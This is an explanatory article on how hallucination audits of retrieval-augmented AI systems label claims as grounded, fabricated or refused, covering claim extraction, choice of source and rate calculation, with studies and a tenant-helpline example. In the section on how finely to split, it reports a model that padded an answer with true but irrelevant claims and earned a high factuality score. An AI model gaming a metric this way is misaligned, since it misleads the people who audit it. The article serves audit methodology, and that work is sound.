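# Labelling factual claims in hallucination audits: grounded, fabricated and honest refusal

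## What a hallucination audit does

A hallucination audit tests an AI system that answers questions from a set of documents. The auditors ask the system questions, split each answer into separate factual claims, and label each claim according to whether the documents support it, contradict it, or contain nothing on the point. They use a separate label when the system declines to answer. They then use the label counts to estimate how far people can rely on the system.

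A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. "Hallucination" is the usual word for output from such a model that reads plausibly but is false, or that has no source. Being false and lacking a source are different faults, and much of the difficulty in labelling comes from that difference.

### How a system answers from documents

The design discussed here is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Suppose a chat helpline for tenants works this way, using a single tenancy handbook. The handbook has two rules on rent increases. For monthly tenancies, a landlord must give two months' written notice. A tenant may appeal to the tribunal within 28 days.

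The operators first cut the handbook into short passages and store them in an index. When a tenant asks a question, a search component compares it with the stored passages, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It selects the closest few passages, and sometimes a second model reorders them and drops the weakest. The software then gives the language model the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer only from the passages, and the model writes the reply.

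GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant, does this on a much larger scale. It launched in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 and draws on 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters the pages for current and authoritative material, splits them into sections that keep their headings, searches by meaning, and weights the results by document type. The pipeline also checks the finished answer before the user sees it.

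### Where the answer can go wrong

The document may be missing or outdated. If the handbook has no page on appeal fees, no search will find one. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, by the research organisation tairc, describes a benefits assistant that retrieves perfectly from an old manual and still answers incorrectly.

In other cases, the document exists but the search returns the wrong part of it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a working pipeline and sorted its errors by the stage that caused them. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the explanation because the document had been split in a way that left the country's name in a different passage, and this one said only "the country". Another question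 was where a company called Retail Emporium trades its shares. The documents did not contain the answer, but the highest-ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system named the New York Stock Exchange.

The third possibility is that the right passage reaches the model and the answer departs from it. Leung and colleagues asked for the medical history of a patient whose records described him as generally healthy before his symptoms began, and the answer said he had Parkinson's disease, with tremors. In a subtler case, the passages had nothing about a company's fundraising in December 2018, and the system replied that the company had raised no funds. A tenancy helpline would make the same mistake if it told a tenant that appeals are free because the handbook lists no fee. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reported that when the passages were not enough to answer from, every model it tested often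 gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The tenant sees only a wrong sentence, whichever of these causes produced it. The cause matters to the operator, because better instructions to the model won't supply a missing page. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents out of their classification. An audit that does the same can give good marks to a helpline whose handbook is out of date.

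### Faithful to the source, or true

A claim is faithful if the source supports it, and true if the world is as the claim describes. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful. If Parliament changed the notice period last month and the handbook still has the old one, the helpline's answer of "two months" is faithful but false. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, therefore uses "grounded" to mean backed by the source, not correct.

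Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two standards precisely in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual standard, it counts as hallucinated if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific, checkable claims is untrue. Both standards pass a bare correct answer and fail a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. If the added detail is true but missing from the reference, only the faithfulness standard fails the answer.

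The right standard depends on what the system is for. Valjakka and colleagues object to the faithfulness standard in tests of general knowledge, where it penalises correct elaborations, but accept that it is often the right target for RAG. That seems reasonable for a helpline, because its operator has promised answers from the handbook and tenants can check the answers against it.

In practice, the distinction between groundedness and factual accuracy can blur. The Government Digital Service scores them separately, but it counts an answer as grounded if it follows the GOV.UK content retrieved for it, and as accurate if its facts agree with GOV.UK sources. Because both criteria rely on the government's own pages, an error in the guidance could pass both.

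### What vendors have meant by "hallucination-free"

Sellers of AI products have used the word "hallucination" in quite different promises, which is a practical reason to define the labels before counting anything. In October 2023 LexisNexis, a legal publisher, announced a research assistant with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Wellen, writing for the company in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, explained that the promise covered only the linked citations and that "our promise is not perfection". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had gone further and told customers that its tool did not make up facts at all. Both quotations appear in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, in which LLRX also found that LexisNexis later retitled Wellen's post, replacing "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy".

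An answer that links to a real but irrelevant court case is consistent with the LexisNexis promise. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, counts such an answer as a hallucination because its definition also covers false claims that a source supports a statement. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) of Thomson Reuters wanted to replace the word "hallucination" with "errors". He argued that people often use "hallucination" for fabrications alone, while customers worry at least as much about statements from real cases that are wrong for the question.

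Readers can't interpret a hallucination rate unless someone has defined what it counts. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general thought the figure was likely inaccurate. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the resulting settlement requires the company to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. The company denies any violation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024).

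### The audit, step by step

Auditors first choose the questions. Most should have answers in the documents, but auditors also need some that don't, to test whether the system declines when it should. *RECTIFY* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing RAG systems, used 100 questions about a set of invented companies, 84 answerable and 16 not. The researchers wrote the documents themselves, so they knew where every answer was and could tell whether a search had failed or the document didn't exist. They acknowledge that their small collection is narrower than a real one.

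*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) got its unanswerable questions by accident. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 questions, found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer, and kept those 18 questions as "canaries". This is a small sample for estimating a rate, because one more invented answer changes the result by over five percentage points.

A question can also be unanswerable because it has a false premise, lacks a necessary detail or is ambiguous, three reasons that *CoverSynth* (2026) adds to gaps in the documents. A tenant who asks why the handbook allows only 14 days for an appeal is starting from a false premise. One who asks "Am I too late?" without giving a date has left out a detail needed for the answer.

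The questions themselves need checking. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had a practising internist review all 160 of theirs, and 40 carry a correction from that review. (Their system wrote its answers without retrieval and consulted the guidelines only afterwards, so it differs from a helpline, but the audit ran through much the same steps.)

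Next the auditors collect the answers and the passages that the search returned for each. Without the passages, they cannot tell whether an error came from the search or from the writing. tairc recommends also recording the document version, the search settings, the instructions to the model and the model version, so that others can reproduce the result. At this stage the auditors also specify the source, which is the material they will check claims against. It might be the retrieved passages or the whole handbook, and the handbook can support a claim that the retrieved passages do not.

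Say that a tenant has asked about a rent increase, and the helpline answers:

"Your landlord must give two months' written notice. You can appeal to the tribunal within 30 days. The appeal fee is £100. The handbook does not say whether hearings are held online."

The auditors split this into claims, the smallest statements that a person can separately check as supported or not. On a quick reading there are four, one per sentence, though the second sentence arguably contains two, the right to appeal and the deadline. At this step, Masimov and colleagues also set apart statements about the individual patient, which no general guideline can confirm or refute.

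The next step is to assign labels. On a first pass, the sentence about notice is grounded because the handbook supports it. The 30-day deadline is contradicted because the deadline in the handbook is 28 days. The £100 fee is unsupported because the handbook neither supports nor contradicts it. The last sentence is an honest refusal because it declines to answer and gives a true reason.

Each label is open to dispute. The handbook's two months apply to monthly tenancies, and the answer omits that condition. The 30 days may be a mistake in copying a real rule, and it is not clear that such a mistake should get the same label as a fee with no source. The fee might really be £100, and auditors disagree on whether a claim must be false to count as fabricated. The reason given for the refusal is true only if no page of the handbook deals with online hearings, and the model had only a few passages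 from it.

Auditors also use different names for the labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) sorts claims into entailed, contradicted and baseless, which correspond roughly to the first three labels here, and has no equivalent of the fourth. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) judges refusals separately, by whether the state of the evidence justified declining.

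Since two careful people can label the same claim differently, a second rater (a person or a model that assigns labels) repeats some or all of the work. In *EvidentialRAG*, two people independently labelled 200 answers. Auditors commonly report the result as Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. Two automated checkers in the cardiology audit agreed on 74.2% of their verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.505. Masimov and colleagues also checked by hand all 606 instances in which the first checker had flagged a claim as refuted. They confirmed 284 as true hallucinations and attributed 235 to mistakes by the checker; most of the rest came from differences between sources or between editions of a guideline. Counting every flagged instance as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the total.

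After labelling the claims, the auditors compute rates, which depend heavily on the denominator. If contradicted and unsupported claims both count as fabricated, the helpline's fabrication rate is two claims in four, or 50%. If the auditors exclude the refusal because it asserts nothing about rents or appeals, the rate is two in three, or about 67%. If they count whole answers instead of claims, it is one in one, or 100%.

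Published figures also need careful reading. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90% and, separately, an answer rate of 88% for questions within the assistant's scope. Many of the answers marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question, so the 10% inaccuracy rate is not a fabrication rate.

Finally, the auditors turn the rates into a rating, such as low or high risk. The rating has to account for refusals as well as fabrications, because a helpline that declined every question would never invent a fee or a deadline but would be useless to tenants.

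## Splitting an answer into claims

A claim is the smallest statement that a rater can check by itself. This definition gives a reason to keep splitting an answer, but also to stop before a piece loses the words that fix its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that splitting has no natural end. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but further splitting could also produce the claim "California exists".

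Auditors therefore need a rule for when to stop splitting. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a claim as a single event or state plus the modifiers needed to identify it. By that rule, "Your landlord must give two months' written notice" is one claim. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a study of RAG systems with conflicting evidence, gives instructions to split a conjunction whenever its parts could receive different labels. If auditors extend that rule to modifiers, the landlord sentence contains two claims, because a handbook could require two months' notice without requiring it in writing.

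### The steps of extraction

Suppose the helpline writes: "Rent increases are stressful. If you rent monthly, your landlord must give two months' notice, and it has to be in writing." The auditor drops the first sentence because no tenancy handbook could confirm or refute it. In the second, the auditor replaces "it" with "notice of a rent increase" and keeps the condition about monthly tenancies. Splitting at "and" then gives two claims: a landlord must give monthly tenants two months' notice of a rent increase, and a landlord must give monthly tenants that notice in writing. Both claims need the condition, because without it they would cover tenancies that the rule does not.

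Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, works in much this order, using a language model for each step. It looks for two kinds of ambiguity: unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and unclear structure. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If a group of readers would probably disagree on the meaning, Claimify discards the sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids inventing a meaning but removes material from the audit, so auditors should report how many sentences they lost this way.

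Missing context can be hard to spot. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence says that John Smith expressed support for government regulations while on a podcast about electric vehicles, and an extractor shortens it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes AI regulation and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore check each claim twice, as extracted and with all its context restored. They count a fault if the verdict changes, or if the evidence used to support the short version does not support the full one. Roughly four in five claims had no such fault under each of the four extraction methods they compared.

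A claim should keep its qualifiers. The extraction rules in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) split "Role available in Menlo Park and Seattle" into two claims, but forbid separating a condition or a relative clause from its main clause. The extractor must also work from the answer alone. If the helpline's answer leaves out the condition about monthly tenancies and the extractor adds it from the handbook, the audit will miss the error.

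### From FActScore to current practice

The method became widely known through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators revised a model's draft list of "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and a second group checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer,

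and a system's score is the average over the answers it gave, leaving out those in which it declined. ChatGPT, as it then was, scored 58.3%. Its sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is the main argument for going below the sentence.

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, and the method worked less well on other kinds of text. Song and colleagues found that FActScore left pronouns unresolved ("His notable film credits include The Game"). Its successor, SAFE, produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their own method, VeriScore, uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns, keeps modifiers attached, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. Three raters compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. But their instructions were to choose the list with the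 most checkable and least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was meant to improve. The test was not designed to measure how much checkable content VeriScore loses.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured that loss a year later, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
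| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer but missed more than two-fifths of its details. DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt, captured the most details but also introduced the most distortion. These figures come from Claimify's own developers, who used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to judge them. When they labelled 80 of the claims by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o's verdict on five.

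Later in 2025 the same two researchers built a hallucination detector on top of Claimify. The detector, described in *VeriTrail* (2025), divides each claim further into sub-claims to help it find evidence. It gives a verdict only on the whole claim, which counts as supported only if every part of it is.

Models now routinely extract claims from answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), one small model splits the sentences, resolves references, restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison, adds context such as presuppositions, and finally checks that each claim is verifiable.

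*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is designed to combine fine splitting with full context. Its example text states that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, which writes every fact as subject, relation and object, splits this into four units, while VeriScore splits it into two sentences. TriQua also records two facts, but it attaches the year and the exclusion to the second as qualifiers and scores each fact and qualifier separately. If only the year is wrong, one of VeriScore's two claims fails, compared with one of TriQua's four units.

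TriQua's scores for 157 biographies correlated with human scores at about 0.9, though the two older methods came close. On short claims that came with their evidence, every splitting method did worse overall than giving the model the whole claim to check. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to strictness, because the whole claim fails if any piece is rejected, even by mistake. For a one-sentence helpline reply, splitting may help more with locating an error than with detecting it.

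### Errors that the splitting adds

Estimates of extraction quality vary with what the researchers looked for. An extractor can state each claim faithfully and still return a different number of claims each time it runs. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the extractor had missed three. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them, and two annotators agreed that 24 of 300 extracted items were not claims.

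A rarer error is worse for an audit. A model that extracts claims may correct a mistake while restating it, and the corrected claim then passes (*DecMetrics*, 2025). For example, an extractor that has seen the tenancy rules might turn the helpline's "30 days" into "28 days". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy the answer's wording exactly, but that leaves pronouns unresolved. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, which seems a better compromise because a rater can see what the extractor added.

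Auditors can also compare each claim with the sentence it came from and discard any that the sentence does not support, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) recommends. One method in that study turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil". This filter catches content added during splitting, but not content left out. Under the annotation guideline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), people mark each extracted fact as complete, incomplete or compound, and look for duplicates.

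### How finely to split

The share of ungrounded claims in the helpline's original answer depends on how finely the answer is split. Splitting it by sentence and leaving out the refusal gives three factual claims, two of which (the deadline and the fee) are not grounded, a rate of 67%. A finer split gives five claims: two months' notice, notice in writing, appeal to the tribunal, the 30-day deadline, and the fee. The same two are not grounded, so the rate is 40%. TriQua's scheme would probably also count the bare duty to give notice, making six claims and lowering the rate to 33%.

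Splitting an answer into claims weights each sentence by the number of details in it. Here, that gave more weight to the correct sentence about notice. If the helpline had also invented payment rules for its made-up fee, finer splitting would have given more weight to the fabricated details.

Wanner and colleagues showed the effect on a large scale by applying different splitting methods to the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography that were supported by its own sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the biographies' FActScore changed too. Two systems' rates are therefore comparable only if the same extractor, with the same instructions, processed both sets of answers.

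A system can also lower its fabrication rate by padding its answers with true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information and then described garden designers in general. The reward formula used in training gave this response 0.93 for factuality. For the models that answered at length, precision (the share of claims with support) fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions when the researchers stopped crediting supported but irrelevant claims. A helpline would lower its fabrication rate if it added three true but useless sentences from the handbook to every reply.

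Answers without any claims need a rule too. One model in that study answered most general questions in a word or so, and VeriScore usually extracted no claims from those answers. The model's precision was 0.101 when the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 0.781 when they excluded them.

### Hedges, opinions, advice and inferences

If the helpline writes "The fee is probably £100", the rules in *EvoTrustRAG* drop the hedge, so the claim is that the fee is £100. This stops a system from escaping the audit by adding "probably" to everything. It also hides the warning the tenant received, so auditors should record the hedge separately. Some words that look like hedges are part of the content. In "Your landlord may send the notice by email", "may" means "is allowed to", and the claim is wrong without it.

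Opinions are easier to handle. When a sentence mixes opinion and fact, the auditor should drop the opinion and keep the fact, as Claimify would do. For example, "The tribunal is a sensible choice and charges nothing" should become "The tribunal charges nothing".

VeriScore excludes advice, which seems a mistake for a helpline. An instruction such as "Keep a copy of the notice" is neither true nor false, so it can't be verified against web search results, as VeriScore does with claims, but a rater can check whether a handbook contains it. Advice can also presuppose facts. "Pay the £100 fee before the hearing" presupposes that there is a fee, and an extractor that discards the sentence because it is an instruction would miss a fabricated fee.

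Inferences are the hardest to split. If an auditor cuts "Your landlord gave one month's notice, so the increase is invalid" at "so", this leaves a fact that the tenant supplied and a bare conclusion, and loses the step between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Andrew Johnson's impeachment setting a precedent for later ones, which loses its point when split. In the tenant's case, the auditor can write the step as a separate claim that too little notice makes an increase invalid. *VeriTrail* requires the source to strongly imply the whole claim, so that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. The handbook requires two months' notice but doesn't say what follows if the landlord gives less, so this claim probably fails.

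### Why not judge the whole answer at once

Given these difficulties, an auditor might prefer to ask people whether the whole answer is faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people making this judgement apply the strict standard, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. They used four benchmarks in which each text, usually a summary, has a single human label. The largest contained 20,000 summaries, and the others contained between 563 and 1,017 texts each.

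The benchmarks had no labels for individual sentences, so five language models marked each sentence 1 if faithful and 0 if not. The researchers combined these marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies a strict rule, giving 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets 0.67. They then compared how well each score correlated with the human label. They proved that the minimum must correlate better if people follow the strict rule and the models' errors are rare enough.

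The mean did better than the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model, the correlations on the 20,000 summaries were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. It seems that people often judged a text faithful when most of its sentences were.

The manual review is easier to interpret than the correlations. The researchers looked for texts that people had labelled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the texts labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked a sample of 78 rejected sentences against the source documents and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The team also repeated the analysis within single sentences and got similar results. In one case, people had accepted a sentence reporting unanimous support for a resolution, although the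 source said only "the ayes have it".

The study has weak points. The researchers did the annotation themselves, and the models were fairly small. The team labelled sentences by hand to show that the models were accurate enough, but on one benchmark more than half were fragments, which left 28 full sentences. The weakest model erred on eight of these, and two more errors would have put it over the permitted limit. The proof also assumes that sentences in a text fail independently. The correlations alone are not conclusive, but together with the confirmed errors they are a good reason to have raters label claims and derive the answer's verdict from those labels.

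### From claim rates to answer rates

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that fail. An answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one failure, which is what *EvoTrustRAG* reports; AgenticFinBench gives rates at both levels. Granularity hardly affects the answer-level rate, since the helpline's answer contains a failure whether it has three claims or six. Length affects it a great deal. If each claim fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one failure with probability

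1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of failing, a three-claim answer has about a 3% chance of containing at least one failed claim. For a 40-claim answer, the chance is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Forty claims is not extreme, since the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied had about 35 facts each.

Errors in one answer are not independent, however. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often, and suggested that early errors lead to further ones. Some questions are also much harder than others, and ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the biographies' subjects became more obscure. In a RAG system, the claims in an answer share the same retrieved passages. The deadline, the fee and the tribunal's address may all be wrong if the search misses the handbook's page on appeals.

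If 90% of answers contain no failures and each claim in the other 10% has a 10% chance of failing, the claim-level failure rate is still 1%. But only about 10% of 40-claim answers contain a failure, compared with 33% if every claim failed independently at the 1% rate. A 1% claim rate is compatible with an answer rate as low as 1%, if every claim in the failed answers fails, or as high as 40%, if no two failures share an answer. Auditors should therefore count failed answers directly instead of calculating the answer rate from the claim rate.

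Auditors also need to state how they average. If one answer has a single wrong claim and another has nine correct ones, the failure rate is 10% over all claims, but 50% if they calculate a rate for each answer and then average the rates, as FActScore does. Either way, the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated their margin of error by resampling whole summaries, because sentences from the same summary are correlated. For the same reason, 400 claims from ten long answers are weaker evidence about a helpline than 400 claims from a hundred short ones.

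## When a claim counts as grounded

A claim is grounded in a source if that source supports all of the claim's content, including its qualifiers. The same claim can therefore be grounded in one document and unsupported by another.

### Choosing the source

Suppose a tenant asks the helpline how long she has to appeal against a rent increase. The search returns the handbook's passage on notice but misses the one on appeals. The helpline still answers, "You can appeal to the tribunal within 28 days", probably because that figure was in the model's training data, and it links to the page on notice. Suppose too that Parliament has just cut the period to 21 days, but the handbook still gives 28. The label for the deadline then depends on whether the auditors check it against the retrieved passage, the handbook or current law.

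| Source | Label for "within 28 days" | What the label tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Unsupported | Whether the model kept to the text it received |
| Whole handbook | Grounded | Whether the operator's documents back the answer |
| Cited page | Misgrounded | Whether a tenant who follows the link will find support |
| Governing law | Contradicted | Whether a tenant can safely act on the answer |

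An engineer who wants to know whether the model follows its instructions should check its answers against the retrieved passages. The helpline's answer matched the handbook by luck, and only the retrieved passages or the cited page would reveal the problem. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), at Thomson Reuters' research arm, took this approach in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*. They required an answer to be directly attributable to the legal material provided, without extrapolation. Legal professionals first confirmed that a set of answers followed the text given to the model, and then another model made small changes to make them ungrounded. In one original answer, the duty to preserve evidence ended when the litigation was resolved or when the party no longer expected any. In the altered version, it ended when the party filed a motion to dismiss.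 A rater can catch that change by comparing the answer with the text provided, without knowing whether the original rule is still good law.

Checking claims against the whole collection takes more work. A rater needs only one supporting passage to call a claim grounded, but has to establish that no passage in the collection supports it to call it unsupported. A rater can do this for a single handbook. For the 80,000 pages behind GOV.UK Chat, "unsupported" would in practice mean that the rater searched and found nothing, so the auditors should record how the rater searched.

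Checking a claim against the governing authority demands the most from the rater, who must know which statute or court decision controls the question, where it applies and whether a later one has replaced it.

For the helpline, the whole handbook seems the best main source to check claims against, because the operator has promised answers from it. A second label against the cited page is also worthwhile, since that page is the only evidence most tenants will look at. The retrieved passages can help auditors trace why a claim failed.

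### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues chose the governing legal authority as the standard for grounding. They put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without any documents. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for facts about cases, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so they could not choose questions that the tools had already failed.

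The raters labelled whole responses, not separate claims, and judged correctness first. A response was incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that did not matter to the question. It was correct if it was accurate and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. It was a refusal if the tool declined to answer or gave accurate but irrelevant information.

The raters then judged groundedness, but only for correct responses. For example, a system might be asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. "Yes" without a citation is ungrounded. If a response was both misgrounded and ungrounded, the raters labelled it misgrounded, the more serious of the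 two.

The researchers then reduced these labels to three outcomes:

| Correctness | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a legal sense. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarises it perfectly, the summary is grounded under Trautmann and colleagues' definition but misgrounded under theirs. In an early trial, Lexis+ AI explained abortion law using the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the standard and had not been overturned, so comparing the answer with the case would not have revealed the error.

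In this study, "ungrounded" also has a narrower meaning than in most audits and covers only claims that lack a citation. An uncited statement of settled law is therefore ungrounded, even though the law supports it.

The researchers collected the answers between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The results are therefore a record of early products:

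| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searched only a library of practice articles by in-house lawyers, whereas the other two commercial tools could search cases and statutes. Its complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as GPT-4's.

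Magesh and colleagues note that the Westlaw tool's higher hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

The "incomplete" column is hard to interpret because it combines different behaviours. In one example from the raters' instructions, a user asks whether Californian police must tell drivers why they have stopped them. A response about needing a warrant to enter a suspect's home counts as a refusal, although the tool has not declined to answer. The column also includes correct answers without citations. It therefore cannot be used as a refusal rate, and is weak evidence of whether the tools were candid about what they could not answer.

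To test the labels, a fourth rater relabelled 48 responses using only the written instructions, without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 41 of the 48 (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. This is good evidence that an outsider could apply the scheme. But the comparison used only the three final outcomes, so it does not measure how well people agree on whether a citation supports a statement.

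### Degrees of support

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness may be a matter of degree. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, built a finer scale for RAND, an American research organisation. They wrote claims about policy reports and asked AI systems to sort them into six categories of truthfulness. Each claim was judged against the report, so the categories measure grounding.

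*The Mirage of Grounded AI* (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), a ChatGPT-written summary of the study, lists the categories as explicit truth, inferred truth, partial truth, divergent positions, contradicted and unsupported. It reports that an ordinary RAG system chose the right category for 48% of claims, compared with 54% for one that organised the documents as a network of linked facts and 53% for one that read long documents directly. With only two categories, true and false, the scores rose to between 75% and 80%.

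Some of that rise is automatic, because merging categories turns some wrong answers into right ones. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret because, according to the summary, the researchers relied on individual experts' ratings for the 240 claims and did not measure agreement between them. If experts would often have disagreed on the category, some of the systems' apparent errors were reasonable readings.

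However, the summary contains one clear error. One claim described the increases in several signs of stress among teachers as statistically significant, but the report had not described the increase in one of them, difficulty coping, as significant. The expert labelled the claim partly true, and the network-based system labelled it true. With only two categories, the audit would have to label it true or false.

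*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a much larger study, used five labels for claims in the AI-written summaries that appear in Google's search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited, as far as the researchers could collect it. This gave verdicts on 98,020 claims.

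| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The support is broader than the claim, or needs an inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three as unsupported. Together they made up 11.0% of claims, and 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

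The 11.0% rate depends on accepting vague support. In the checker's instructions, for example, a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera is "vague" if the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades". That page doesn't support a claim about the camera. If all vague claims counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%, but some sound inferences would also be marked unsupported.

Other problems raise the figure instead. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which the overviews often cited. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. This assumption is generous, because it also counts claims as supported when another cited page contradicts them.

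Pages can also change after a system answers but before anyone checks its claims. In the climate category, where most searches were about the weather, only 48% of claims had support. The researchers attribute this to forecasts that changed before they saved the pages. Auditors of a live system should therefore save the sources when they collect the answers. For the helpline, that means keeping a copy of the handbook from the same day.

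Xu and colleagues had two people check both steps. They found 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 extracted, as well as 273 facts the extractor had missed. The study has no verdicts on missed facts. The two people then relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, with a kappa of 0.94. After they settled their differences, their labels matched the model's on 98. The model's labels were too favourable on the other two.

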